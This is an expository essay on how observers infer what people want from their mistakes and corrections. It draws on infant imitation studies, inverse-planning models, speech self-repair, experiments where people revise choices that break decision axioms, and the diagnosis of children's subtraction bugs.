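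Children of this age do copy pointless movements. In the group that only saw the adult handle the objects, nine out of ten copied at least one of the adult's arbitrary actions. The children who saw the failures could have copied the misses just as easily, but they generally chose the intended act. They could not have found it by continuing a pattern, because each miss went in a different direction.

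A second experiment tested 60 new children with only the dumbbell. Half watched a person's hand slip off it. The other half watched a machine with pincers grip the dumbbell, pull and slip off in the same way. Afterwards, 60% of the first group pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of the second. Meltzoff concludes that toddlers interpret the movements of people, but not of objects, in terms of goals. He leaves open whether they also think of the goal as something in the person's mind.

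Young children may infer the intentions of some non-human agents as well as those of people. Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues (2006), in *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants*, cite a 2001 study by Johnson, Booth and O'Hearn in which 15-month-olds completed the failed acts of a non-human agent. According to the review *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development*, toddlers sometimes work out what a robot is referring to, for instance if they have seen it interact socially with adults.

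### Do the toys give the answer away?

A child who sees someone dangle beads over the rim of a cylinder can guess what to do next from the objects alone. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, therefore asked whether children needed to think about the adult's goal. They might instead learn from what happens to the objects, or the adult's movements might draw their attention to the parts that fit together.

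To test the first possibility, Huang and colleagues showed some infants each toy before and after the act but hid the act behind a screen. The infants saw beads on the table and then beads in the cylinder. (With the box, they only heard the buzzer.) To test the second possibility, an adult held the matching parts about a centimetre apart for ten seconds and then put them back, without trying to join them. The table shows how often children produced the intended act within 20 seconds in these experiments and in two earlier ones. *Re-enacting intended acts* (Bellagamba and Tomasello, 1999) repeated Meltzoff's experiment with 12- and 18-month-olds, and the table gives the results for the older group.

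| What the child saw | Meltzoff | Bellagamba and Tomasello | Huang and colleagues, first experiment | Huang and colleagues, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The completed act | 76% | 84% | 76% | 70% |
| Failed attempts | 80% | 72% | 54% | 44% |
| The toy before and after | – | – | 48% | 39% |
| The parts held close together | – | – | – | 48% |
| Handling only | 20% | – | 25% | – |

In both of Huang and colleagues' experiments, infants who saw failed attempts did statistically no better than infants who saw the toy before and after or the parts held close together. Infants' first action was the intended one about 60% of the time after a full demonstration, but only 32% of the time after failed attempts in the first experiment and 24% in the second. Perhaps the infants who saw failed attempts discovered the intended act by playing with the toy, though Meltzoff had searched his own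 recordings for this kind of trial and error and found none.

These results weaken Meltzoff's interpretation without overturning it. Each condition had only ten infants, too few to show that two conditions work equally well. The infants who saw the toy before and after saw the finished result, which those who watched failures never did, so the two groups could have reached similar scores in different ways. The condition in which the parts were held close together is harder for Meltzoff to explain, although an adult who holds a loop at the tip of a prong for ten seconds does look about to hang it there. Meltzoff's interpretation is supported by the fact that few children pulled the dumbbell apart after watching the machine move it much as the person had. But he tried the machine only with the dumbbell, the one toy without separate parts to bring together. Huang and colleagues accept that reading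 an adult's intentions may well matter in everyday imitation, where voices and faces help.

Across the four experiments, children usually learned somewhat less from failed attempts than from full demonstrations. Failed attempts did best in Meltzoff's experiment, where the two were nearly equal. Huang and colleagues think their own figures may be lower partly because they put near misses in a separate category. Age also matters, since Bellagamba and Tomasello's 12-month-olds seldom completed the acts they had seen fail.

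That does not mean that 12-month-olds fail to understand goals. Schwier and colleagues point out that the task requires a child to imagine and produce a result that nobody has shown them. They removed that requirement by having an adult make a toy dog walk up to a house, nudge forward twice at the door and then jump in through the chimney. The door was locked for half of the 32 infants and open for the rest, but the dog made the same movements either way. The infants then got the dog, with the door open for everyone. Of the 16 who had seen the dog use the chimney when the door was open, 13 used the chimney at least once, compared with 7 of the 16 who had seen the door locked. The infants seem to have treated the chimney as part of the plan when the door was open and as a way round an obstacle when it was locked, although the difference appeared mainly on the second try.

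Other evidence about infants this young is less favourable. An influential study suggested that 11-month-olds expect a hand to keep reaching for the same object after the object swaps places with another. Several laboratories jointly repeated the study, and *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions* (2019) reports that infants anticipated the hand's path rather than its goal.

### When a success follows the failure

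Outside the laboratory, people who fail often try again and succeed, so an observer sees both the failure and the success. *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn* (Fagard, Rat-Fischer and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment that compares seeing both with seeing only the success. One group of 16-month-olds watched an experimenter use a rake to retrieve a toy car that was out of reach. Another group first saw her stretch her arm towards the car in vain and say "I can't get it", then saw her use the rake. Infants who had seen the failed reach later used the rake on the toy significantly more than those who had seen only the successful demonstration.

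Two further groups helped to rule out simpler explanations. In one, a hidden magnet moved the car to draw attention to it before the demonstration. In the other, the experimenter stretched her arm towards an empty spot. Neither helped infants as much as the failed reach. The study was small, with 14 infants in each group, and infants got credit for bringing the rake to the toy even if they did not retrieve the toy. Still, it is direct evidence that seeing a failure can add something to seeing a success. Fagard and colleagues think that the polished demonstration left infants unsure what the experimenter wanted, and that the failed reach made her goal clear.

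Learning the goal in advance can also help older children. In *Understanding "prior intentions" enables two-year-olds to imitatively learn a complex task*, Carpenter, Call and Tomasello had 96 children watch an experimenter pull out a pin and open a box. Knowing what she intended helped children learn the task. An observer who knows the goal can tell which parts of a demonstration serve it.

A failure can also show how something works. Want and Harris (2001), in *Learning from other people's mistakes*, found that most 3-year-olds fully solved a tool problem after watching an adult get it wrong and then right, whereas 2-year-olds managed only part of the solution. Horner and Whiten (2007), in *Learning From Others' Mistakes?*, describe the problem as a clear tube with a reward inside and a trap in its floor. Pushing the reward from one end gets it out, and pushing from the other end drops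 it into the trap. The adult clearly wanted the reward, so the error helped the children understand the trap rather than the adult's goal.

Even that benefit may depend on how the task is set up. Want and Harris turned the tube round between trials, so a child could succeed by switching sides each time. Horner and Whiten put the trap in the middle and randomly varied which side of it the reward was on. The 3- and 4-year-olds who had seen an error and a success then got the reward in a median of 55% of trials. For those who had seen only successes, the median was 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Nine children aged 5 and 6 mostly solved the task whatever they had seen.

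Horner and Whiten also gave the task to chimpanzees. After at least 80 trials, two learned to correct themselves. When the food got close to the trap, they pulled the tool out and pushed from the other end, but they might trap the food again on the next trial. They also held a hand under the solid tube, apparently to catch food that could not fall through it. Their self-corrections made it obvious that they wanted the food out of the tube, but it would have been wrong to infer that they understood how the tube worked.

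### A model with three places to go wrong

Adults who watch someone make mistakes on a puzzle can explain them in several ways. The model by Alanqary and colleagues includes three: the person may have mixed up the goal, not planned far enough ahead, or slipped in carrying out the plan.

Even within the limit on how far it plans, the agent can search badly. It scores each situation s by f(s), the number of steps needed to get there plus a guess at the number still to go. It chooses which to examine next with probability proportional to exp(−f(s)/γ), so a larger γ makes the search more random. In the version that best fitted people's judgements about a maze, γ was 0.5. At that value, an agent comparing two situations whose scores differ by one step examines the worse one first about 12% of the time. The guess at the remaining distance also ignores locked doors, so an agent that doesn't think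 far ahead will head straight for a gem and discover too late that it needed another key.

An observer has to work backward from the agent's moves to its goal. Alanqary and colleagues do this with Sequential Inverse Plan Search, an algorithm from the earlier paper by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. The algorithm starts with 100 imaginary agents for each possible goal, and each makes its own plan with its own limits and mistakes. Whenever the real agent moves, the imaginary agents whose plans fit the move gain weight and the others lose it. The probability of each goal is the total weight of the imaginary agents pursuing it. Imaginary agents plan further only when their plans run out, so the algorithm doesn't have to solve the whole puzzle before it starts.

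Alanqary and colleagues compared the algorithm's answers with those of people they recruited online. In the first experiment, an agent walked through a maze to collect one of three coloured gems, some behind locked doors, and each key worked only once. The 18 participants who remained after exclusions watched 16 animations that paused at certain points, and at each pause they chose the gem or gems the agent most likely wanted. In some animations, the agent made no mistakes. In others, it took a few wrong steps, went back for a key it had neglected, or wasted a key and could no longer reach the gem it wanted. In the second experiment, 27 participants watched an agent stack blocks and chose from a list of five words it might be spelling.

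The model's probabilities closely matched the participants' average judgements, with a correlation of 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 with the blocks. Alanqary and colleagues had tuned the model to those judgements, but it did well across most other settings they tried. They then removed one kind of mistake at a time from the model. In the maze, a model that allowed only for slips did slightly better than the full model when the agent slipped, but much worse when the agent planned badly. With the blocks, models that didn't allow for confused goals did poorly on misspelled towers.

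The Boltzmann-rational model mistook "paer" for a step towards "reap" because "reap" was fewer moves away than "pear". Only the top block of a tower can move. Moving the P to the table, then stacking the A, E and R on it in that order, spells "reap" from the top down in four moves. "Pear" takes six, because the P, A and E all have to come off before any of them can go back in the right order.

In the maze, the Boltzmann model fitted people's judgements best at β = 0.125 (α in Alanqary and colleagues' notation). At that value, an action that makes the route two steps longer is still 78% as likely as the best action. The model can account for a long detour only if β is so low that the agent acts almost at random, and then the agent's good moves are also weak evidence of its goal.

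### What the repair adds

The participants hardly needed to see repairs to infer the goal. When the agent wasted its key on the first door, they already recognised that it wanted the red gem, although it could no longer reach the gem and never repaired the mistake. When the agent spelled "paer", they settled on "pear" as soon as all four letters were in the tower. Their confidence stayed the same when the agent corrected the spelling eight time steps later.

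But the participants had a list of five real words, so they didn't have to wonder whether the agent wanted to spell "paer". Outside an experiment, an observer often has to work out whether something odd was a mistake, and a repair can show that it was.

Suppose Maya is putting up letters for a new shop sign. A passer-by thinks there is an 80% chance that the shop is called Pear and a 20% chance that the owner has chosen the fashionable spelling Paer. If Maya wants "Pear", she puts up "Paer" by mistake 5% of the time. If she wants "Paer", she puts it up correctly 95% of the time. When the passer-by sees "Paer", the probability that she wants "Pear" falls to

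(0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95) = 0.17

Now she swaps the middle letters. Suppose there is a 70% chance that she would do this if "Paer" were a mistake, and a 1% chance if it were what she wanted. The probability that she wants "Pear" then rises from 0.17 to 0.94. If she instead climbs down and leaves the sign alone, it falls to 0.06. The repair makes a large difference here because the passer-by seriously considered that she might want "Paer", which the participants in the experiment had no reason to do.

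A passer-by who saw only the corrected sign would also conclude that Maya wanted "Pear", and with slightly more confidence. The full record also shows that she can put the letters in the wrong order and that she cares enough to climb back up and fix them. If she had left "Paer" on the wall, the passer-by would need to know how often she checks her work before concluding anything about the name.

People can infer the goal without noticing exactly what went wrong. Alanqary and colleagues asked participants about the last two animations they had watched. When there had been a mistake, 81% of participants in the maze experiment and 70% in the block experiment said so. But participants in the block experiment correctly identified slips in execution only 20% of the time. An observer who is right about the goal, and right that there was a mistake, may therefore still be wrong about what kind of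 mistake it was.

### Taking back a word

When speakers correct themselves, which linguists call self-repair, listeners hear both the mistake and the correction. Maya can delete a threat in a written message before her colleague reads it, but if she starts to say the wrong word, he hears it.

In *How Listeners Compensate for Disfluencies in Spontaneous Speech*, Brennan and Schober (2001) had people follow spoken instructions to select a shape on a screen. Some instructions were fluent, while others contained a repair such as "the yel-, uh, purple square". After hearing "purple", listeners chose the right shape faster when the instruction contained this kind of repair than when it was fluent, and they were no less accurate. The repair gave them extra time before "purple", but this cannot fully explain the result, because they were slower when a silence of the same length replaced the abandoned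 word and the "uh". They probably inferred from the interruption that the shape was not yellow.

How much an abandoned word helps the listener depends on what else the speaker could mean. If Maya asks for "the yel-, uh" and the desk holds only a yellow folder and a purple one, her colleague can reach for the purple one before she finishes. Ruling out yellow gives him a full bit of information. With ten folders in ten colours, ruling out yellow leaves nine and gives him only about 0.15 bits.

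The abandoned word can also mislead a listener. Brennan and Schober's listeners made fewer errors when they heard less of the wrong word, such as "yel-" rather than "yellow". The "uh" helped too, because it gave them time to drop the wrong colour before they heard the right one.

A word can still affect how listeners interpret a sentence after the speaker replaces it. Lau and Ferreira (2005), in *Lingering effects of disfluent material on comprehension of garden path sentences*, studied repairs in sentences that are easy to misread, such as "The girl selected for the role celebrated." Many people first take this to mean that the girl selected something. If the speaker says "chosen" and then corrects it to "selected", listeners are more likely to judge the sentence grammatical, because "chosen" allows only the correct reading. If the replaced verb fits only the wrong reading, they are more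 likely to reject the sentence.

Some replacements refine the original words rather than withdraw them. If Maya says "the yellow folder, the mustard one", she has made her request more precise, and a colleague who rules out yellow will bring the wrong folder. If she instead replaces "yellow" with "purple", she may have changed her mind while speaking. In that case, "yellow" correctly named the folder she first wanted, and her colleague has heard both her abandoned goal and her current one.

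## When people revise a choice, which version shows what they want

When a speaker corrects "yellow" to "purple", the listener usually has good reason to act on the second word. It is less obvious which version shows what a person wants when they revise a choice. In the early 1950s, the statistician Leonard Savage chose between gambles that the economist Maurice Allais had devised, and Savage's choices broke a rule of his own theory of rational decisions. On reflection, he changed his mind and wrote that he had "corrected an error", but Allais thought the original choices were reasonable.

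Economists infer what people want from what they choose, so a mistaken choice can mislead them. A pension adviser who sees a client avoid risky options will recommend safe investments, but if the client misread the questions, the advice may not suit her. Some economists therefore show people their choices, point out where they conflict, and let them choose again. They hope that if the first choice was a mistake, the revision will show what the person wanted.

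### Rules that people endorse and then break

In an influential experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, which of six rules they wanted their choices to follow. The rules were all axioms, the basic principles from which economists build theories of rational choice. One was transitivity, the rule that someone who picks A over B and B over C should also pick A over C.

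Participants saw each rule as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries with prizes of up to $30. They decided whether to let the rule choose for them or to choose for themselves. The experimenters might apply the rule to actual lotteries and pay out on the result, so anyone who wanted to follow a rule only some of the time had a reason to turn it down.

People might agree to any rule an economist shows them, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each standard rule as a control. Under the opposite of transitivity, someone who picks A over B and B over C must pick C over A. Participants endorsed the standard rules about 85% of the time and the control rules about 10% of the time.

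In the second stage, participants answered 33 lottery questions that Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected because people in earlier studies tended to break the rules on them. People who had endorsed a rule were no more likely to follow it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not endorsed it, a difference that could easily be chance. An observer who saw only the lottery choices could not have worked out who wanted to follow the rules.

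In the third stage, anyone who had broken a rule they endorsed saw the rule and their choices side by side, with a neutral note that following the rule would have led to a different choice. They could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. Across 468 conflicts with the standard rules, people changed their lottery choices to fit the rule 47% of the time, dropped the rule 13% and left the conflict in place 37%. With the control rules, they more often dropped the rule (35%) than changed their choices to fit it (20%).

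Nielsen and Rehbeck define a mistake as a violation that someone would not stand by after understanding the rule and what it implies for their choices. They therefore count the 47% as mistaken lottery choices and the 13% as mistaken endorsements.

### One conflict, several repairs

An example that Nielsen and Rehbeck give of the third stage shows how much depends on the way someone resolves a conflict. Suppose Maya can choose among three lotteries, each of which pays nothing if she loses:

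- Black: a 20% chance of $10
- Grey: a 40% chance of $6
- White: a 20% chance of $7

A woman picks black from several options, including grey. When she can have only black or grey, she picks grey. These choices break a rule she has endorsed, independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that removing an option she didn't pick should not change her choice. She can respond to this conflict in several ways.

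- She can switch to grey in the question with three lotteries, which suggests that she prefers the better odds.
- She can switch to black in the question with two, which suggests that she prefers the bigger prize.
- She can drop the rule and keep both choices.
- She can leave everything as it is and go on endorsing a rule that she breaks.

Switching to grey and switching to black satisfy the rule equally well, but they reveal opposite preferences. To tell what Maya wants, an observer therefore has to know which choice she changed, not just that she made a change to fit the rule.

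The white lottery may explain the conflict. It offers a smaller prize than black at the same odds, so it makes black look good by comparison but gives Maya no information about grey. If that comparison swayed her, her choice between black and grey alone is the better guide to what she wants. Grey also pays more on average, $2.40 against $2.00. But Maya might still prefer a chance at $10, and if she switches to black after seeing both answers, an observer has some reason to believe her.

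### The rules that people return to

The overall 47% figure combines six rules, which people treated very differently. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data one rule at a time in *Reconsidering mistakes*. The table shows Nielsen and Rehbeck's original figures for how often people resolved a conflict by changing their lottery choices.

| Rule | What it requires | Changed choices to fit the rule | Changed choices to fit its opposite |
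|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | Removing an option you didn't pick doesn't change your pick | 78% | 14% |
| Transitivity | If you pick A over B and B over C, you pick A over C | 66% | 0% |
| Consistency | You make the same choice when the question comes up again | 79% | 43% |
| Branch independence | If two lotteries share a part, replacing that part in both doesn't change your pick | 55% | 25% |
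| Independence | If you pick A over B, you still do when each is mixed in the same way with a third lottery | 34% | 24% |
| Stochastic dominance | You pick a lottery that gives at least as good a chance of beating any amount you name | 29% | 44% |

Bayle and colleagues reproduced the original results exactly with the original code. They then corrected for some people being counted many times because they broke many rules. After that correction, people were reliably more likely to revise towards the standard rule than towards its opposite for only two rules, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity.

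This is weak evidence that people did not see their violations of consistency and branch independence as mistakes. So few participants endorsed the opposite rules that the last column covers only seven conflicts for consistency and eight for branch independence. The evidence is stronger for independence, because Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated that part of the experiment online with 500 people. These participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts and to fit its opposite in 31%.

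Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment with 451 people, testing only the rule about irrelevant alternatives. Nielsen and Rehbeck had reused the same pair of lotteries for several three-lottery questions, so one answer could conflict with several others and nobody could tell which needed changing. Bayle and colleagues gave each three-lottery question its own matching pair. They found that 78% of participants endorsed the rule and 51% endorsed its opposite, so at least 29% endorsed both. Since the two contradict each other, an endorsement is not always a considered judgement.

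Participants who endorsed the rule and then broke it changed their choices to fit it 21% of the time on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. By the same measure, the rates in the original laboratory experiment were 71% and 17%. In both experiments, people revised their choices more often to fit the rule than to fit its opposite, but most people in the new experiment did not revise theirs.

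Bayes' rule shows what these rates imply about a person who does revise. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Maya really wants to follow a rule. Suppose also that people who don't want to follow it revise as often as participants did for the opposite rule, out of politeness or confusion. If Maya changes her choices to fit the rule, the observer's probability becomes

0.71 / (0.71 + 0.17) = 0.81

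with the laboratory rates for irrelevant alternatives. It becomes 0.75 with the rates from the new experiment, and stays at 0.50 with the online rates for independence. Revisions were much rarer in the new experiment, but each was almost as informative. A revision towards independence told the observer nothing, because people revised towards its opposite just as often.

### People who stand by their choices

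Some people keep a choice after hearing the case against it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent studies of a form of independence, the kind of rule that Savage had broken. Humphrey and Kruse gave participants arguments against their own choices and then let them choose again. Many still broke the rule. Slovic and Tversky had found the same in 1974, with only 29 people and no real money at stake.

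To show why someone might break a rule on purpose, Herweg and colleagues use two lotteries that depend on the same random number from 1 to 100.

| Number drawn | 1–18 | 19–38 | 39–80 | 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30. The first gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second 38%, so stochastic dominance requires choosing the first. But a person who takes the first lottery and draws the number 90 gets nothing and knows that the other would have paid €30. Someone who wants to avoid that regret could choose the second lottery and keep that choice when given the chance to revise it.

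Herweg and colleagues suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design had favoured the standard rules, partly because almost any rule looks sensible next to its opposite. Herweg's team left out the control rules, displayed the lotteries to make possible regrets visible, and let people reconsider all their choices, including those that broke no rule. Among 237 participants, endorsement ranged from 40% for branch independence to 83% for stochastic dominance.

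They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the rule and following it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations they could classify this way were intentional. When they left out people who had not endorsed the rule at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule. For transitivity, it fell from 73% to 43%.

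Herweg and colleagues' definitions treat inaction unevenly. A participant who rejected a rule at the start, broke it and then changed nothing counts as breaking it intentionally, even if she was only tired, but a participant can count as mistaken only if she revises something. The clearest intentional violations come from people who first endorsed a rule and then dropped it when they saw their choices. These make up 29% of the violations classed as intentional.

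*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) found much more movement towards the rules. The experimenters asked 596 Cornell students to make imaginary investments for retirement. Some questions presented the same choice in two ways, for example as a gamble in two steps and as a single gamble with the same overall odds. When a student's answers differed, the experimenters showed the student both and asked whether it made sense to choose the same thing each time. The student could then change either answer, both or neither.

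Among the 237 students who attended two sessions, inconsistent answers fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible, and violations of transitivity fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that random variation in the students' answers fell by 70%, while their average willingness to take risks did not clearly change. In terms of the Boltzmann-rational model, the revised answers looked like those of people with similar preferences and a higher β.

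The students' answers did not come to follow every rule more closely. One rule required the same decision whether or not the screen also showed events that could have happened earlier but hadn't. Their answers were as inconsistent on this point at the end as at the beginning, so many students may really have cared about what might have been.

Other experimenters let people revise their choices without mentioning a rule or pointing out a conflict. Breig and Feldman did this with choices about how to divide money between risky options. Herweg and colleagues report that revised choices in such studies generally fit expected utility theory better. In this standard theory, people weight the value of each outcome by its probability. The method puts less pressure on people to agree with the experimenter, but Nielsen and Rehbeck object that participants learn nothing about the rule, so a researcher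 can see that two answers differ but not which one the person favours.

### Other reasons to revise, or not to

People may revise because they want to look consistent. Benjamin and colleagues accept that explaining a conflict to people creates some of this pressure in any experiment. As a check, they also showed students pairs of answers that were already consistent, which made up about half of the total. Students revised 1.9% of those pairs and 46.0% of the inconsistent ones.

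So the students were not changing answers just because they were asked to look again. But the check can't rule out embarrassment, since students had no reason to be embarrassed by a consistent pair of answers. The rule they kept breaking is better evidence against that explanation, because they faced the same pressure there and did not give in to it.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment gives more reason for caution. Participants also answered puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. When their lottery choices conflicted with the independence rule, those who scored below average on the puzzles changed their choices to fit the rule in 36% of cases and dropped the rule in 17%. Those who scored above average changed their choices in 27% and dropped the rule in 30%. If careful thought led people to revise towards the rule, the better puzzle solvers should have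 done so more often. Some of the lower scorers may have just deferred to the rule.

Deferring to a rule can also be a sensible way to settle a close choice. One participant wrote that the choices that broke the rule were the ones that had "troubled me most", and that they had changed all of them to follow the rule. Someone who finds two lotteries almost equally good loses little by following a rule. The revision then shows that they wanted to settle the matter, but gives little evidence of which lottery they liked more.

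A person who keeps a choice may not have noticed the conflict. Bayle and colleagues think this is why people seldom corrected violations of independence and stochastic dominance, which involve more complicated lotteries than transitivity does. A test by Herweg and colleagues fits that explanation. In their main experiment, 52% of participants violated stochastic dominance at least once. Another 112 people saw the same lotteries with the prizes listed from smallest to largest, and none of them did. This order made it easy to see which lottery was better, but it also hid the possible regrets that might have led people to choose the other one.

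Tiredness has a similar effect. In a version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment with more conflicts to review, participants left 33% unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. Their wish to follow the rules probably hadn't weakened that much within an hour.

Even a sincere belief that the revised version is better can be misleading. In a 2019 working paper, Garcia-Rada and colleagues described a "revision bias" (abstract in Lewis's *Department of duh*, 2019). Across nine studies, people rated things more highly because they were revisions, even when the changes were trivial, nothing had changed, or the revision was objectively worse. The more business students had changed their résumés, the better they thought the revised versions were. Outside observers preferred original résumés falsely labeled "revised" to revised ones falsely labeled "original".

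Asking people whether they prefer their second choice is therefore not enough. A fairer test would show them both versions some time later, without saying which came first. The same problem could affect developers who train a language model to treat a person's edit as better than the text it replaced.

### Three tests for mistakes, three answers

Economists also have ways to look for mistakes that don't depend on revision. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three of these methods in experiments with more than 4,000 people. They call a choice improvable if someone who had the same information, knew exactly what the chooser wanted and could calculate perfectly would have chosen differently. The term covers sensible shortcuts as well as mistakes, since a person may reasonably accept a slightly worse result to save effort.

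In a typical question, people chose between a 50% chance of $30 and a sure $14, or a sure $16 in another version. Someone who cared only about the average payment would take the sure amount half the time across such questions, but participants took it 74% of the time. When the experimenters divided all the chances by five, making the choice one between a 20% chance of $14 and a 10% chance of $30, participants chose the safer option 15 percentage points less often. This shift breaks the independence rule. Bernheim and colleagues wanted to know whether the caution and the shift were mistakes.

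The first method tests whether participants understood the question by having them fill in a table with the chance and size of each prize. Those who got it wrong had presumably misunderstood. People chose the sure amount more often when their table was right (75%) than when it was wrong (67%), and those with correct tables also showed a larger shift. By this test, neither the preference for the sure amount nor the shift comes from misunderstanding.

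In the second method, the experimenters tested for the same behaviour in questions where it is clearly wrong. They replaced the 50% chance of $30 with a certain payment of 0.5 × $30, which participants had to work out. Anyone who took $14 instead had made an error, because the payment was worth $15. Participants showed similar patterns in these questions, which suggests that the caution and the shift are mistakes in the risky questions too.

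The third method is to ask people how confident they are in each choice and treat low confidence as a warning sign. It gives the opposite result from the second method, because it implies that the choices without the caution or the shift were the ones that could be improved.

Weaknesses in each method help explain the conflict. The tables missed many errors in the questions without risk. Some participants mistakenly thought those questions involved risk, and the patterns largely disappeared among people who understood that the questions had no risk. Low confidence often meant that people feared an unlucky draw or found the options almost equally good, not necessarily that they thought they had chosen badly.

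Bernheim and colleagues did not include revision in this comparison, so the results do not show whether revision would do better. On questions that involved no risk, they could count errors because everyone wants the larger of two certain payments. They could not count errors this way for the gambles, because the right choice depends on how much risk the person wants to take.

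## What students' errors and writers' drafts show

A teacher marking subtraction can count errors easily, as Bernheim and colleagues could in their questions without risk, because she knows the right answer and can usually assume that the child wants it. A wrong answer therefore probably comes from a faulty method or a moment's inattention. Because education researchers take the child's goal for granted, they can often work out which method the child is using.

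### A wrong rule that gives right answers

Suppose a boy called Leo always subtracts the smaller digit in a column from the larger one, even when the smaller digit is on top. For 85 − 32 he writes 53, which the correct method also gives, so his answer can't reveal his rule. For 52 − 37 he takes 2 from 7 and 3 from 5 and writes 25 instead of 15. If his teacher sets only problems like 85 − 32, she could mark hundreds of right answers without learning that he can't borrow.

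The teacher can tell from the answer 25 that something is wrong, but not what. Another child might turn the 2 into 12, forget to reduce the 5 to 4, and also write 25. The teacher needs a problem on which the two faulty rules give different answers, such as 63 − 29. Ben Zeev gives 46 as the answer of a child who follows Leo's rule.

| Problem | Correct method | Takes the smaller digit from the larger | Borrows but doesn't reduce the next column |
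|---|---|---|---|
| 85 − 32 | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| 52 − 37 | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| 63 − 29 | 34 | 46 | 44 |

If the teacher thinks the three methods are equally likely, she starts with 1.58 bits of uncertainty. If children don't make slips, an answer to 85 − 32 removes none of it, an answer to 52 − 37 removes 0.92 bits on average, and an answer to 63 − 29 removes all of it.

Longer problems can distinguish between many more rules. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) lists more than twenty different answers to 15,300 − 9,522 that children could get by subtracting incorrectly. Leo would write 14,222. Everyone who subtracts correctly writes 5,778, but some children may also write it if their faulty rules don't affect this problem.

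### What a score of 60% hides

In 1978, Brown and Burton borrowed the programmers' word "bug" for a faulty rule that a child follows consistently. Schoenfeld (1982), in *Recent Advances in Mathematics Education*, reports that they compared 1,325 students' answers to 15 subtraction problems with a list of common bugs. More than 20% of the answer sheets matched one bug on every problem, and another 20% came close. Bugs could account for more than 40% of the errors.

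For 107 of these students, the original record showed only a score of 60%. They had mastered everything on the test except borrowing from a zero, and they missed all six problems that required it. If a student missed six of the 15 problems at random, the chance of missing exactly those six would be 1 in 5,005.

An observer who treats errors as noise would misjudge these students. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, someone who gets 40% of easy problems wrong must be unreliable or not care much about the answers. But these students made no errors on nine of the problems, and nothing suggests that they cared less about the other six.

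### A team that stopped too soon

Brown and colleagues made a computer game about diagnosing errors, BUGGY, in which a program imitated a child with one bug. Teachers set it sums and tried to work out the rule it was following. One team started from the program's answer of 13 to 17 + 5 and tried similar sums, including 18 + 6. They decided that when a column came to ten or more, the child added the two digits of the total, so 7 + 5 made 12, and 1 + 2 made 3.

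The game tested this idea with 21 + 39. The team's rule gives 51, but the program's answer was 15. All its answers fit a different rule, which is to add up every digit regardless of its column. For 17 + 5, this rule also gives 13, because 1 + 7 + 5 = 13. The two rules agreed on 18 + 6 as well, so the team's second example couldn't distinguish them. With a real child, the team might have spent a lesson correcting a mistake that the child wasn't making.

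When two explanations fit a student's error, a teacher can set another problem to tell them apart. Someone studying a recording has only the problems that came up, and more problems of the same kind may not show which explanation is right.

### How long a bug lasts

A child who writes 25 once may just have made a slip, so Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, conclude that a child has a bug only if it reproduces the child's answers to a whole test, digit by digit. They analysed the work of thousands of students this way. They describe bugs, unlike slips, as "intentional actions reflecting mistaken beliefs about the skill". Leo means to write 25. He has the right goal and follows his method correctly, but he is wrong about how subtraction works.

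In their theory, bugs start when a child has forgotten or never learned part of the method and gets stuck, for instance when the next step is to take 1 from 0. A computer program would stop there, but a child usually improvises. Some children write 0 whenever the top digit is 0, and others copy the bottom digit. Brown and VanLehn think children reject some improvisations as unreasonable, which would explain why certain absurd bugs never turn up.

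A child who is missing a step in a procedure can improvise differently the next time. VanLehn calls this bug migration in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, and has seen one bug replace another within a short time. In a 1990 explanation quoted in *Repair Theory (K. VanLehn)*, he argues that the child's underlying method still lacks the same step, and only the way the child gets around the gap changes. A teacher who looks for one consistent rule behind the errors will then find none, even though the child has the same problem every day.

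This instability limits what anyone can diagnose from answers. Orey and Burton (1992) report in *The Trouble With Error Patterns* that programs that diagnose subtraction errors fail on about half of the children they analyse. Algebra errors look no easier to diagnose. *Toward a Stable Diagnostic Representation of Students' Errors in Algebra* reports that many bugs were unstable and that the stable ones tended to be infrequent. In the same study, another method, rule-space analysis, gave steadier results. Searching for bugs can reveal a lot about some children, but a teacher would be wise to test a child again before relying on the result.

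### Wrong answers from people who understood the question

Occasionally, a record of someone's working also corrects a false impression of what they were trying to do. Brown and colleagues describe a boy whose teacher thought for much of a school year that his arithmetic was random. The researchers thought so too, until they noticed how many ones his answers contained. When a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the 1 he should have carried and forgot the other digit. He did much the same in multiplication, writing only the 4 of 48 for 8 × 6.

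In one of his problems, a family had driven 2,975 miles and had 1,828 still to go, and he had to find the total distance. He answered 3,191, and the teacher concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well as arithmetic. But the teacher never saw the scratch sheet on which he had done the sum. He had understood the question and added the right two numbers, but his faulty rule gave 3,191 instead of 4,803.

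The scratch sheet was the easiest way to find out that the boy had read the question correctly, but someone who knew his rule could also have worked this out by applying the rule to the two distances and getting exactly 3,191. A good model of a person's errors can sometimes make up for a missing record of the process.

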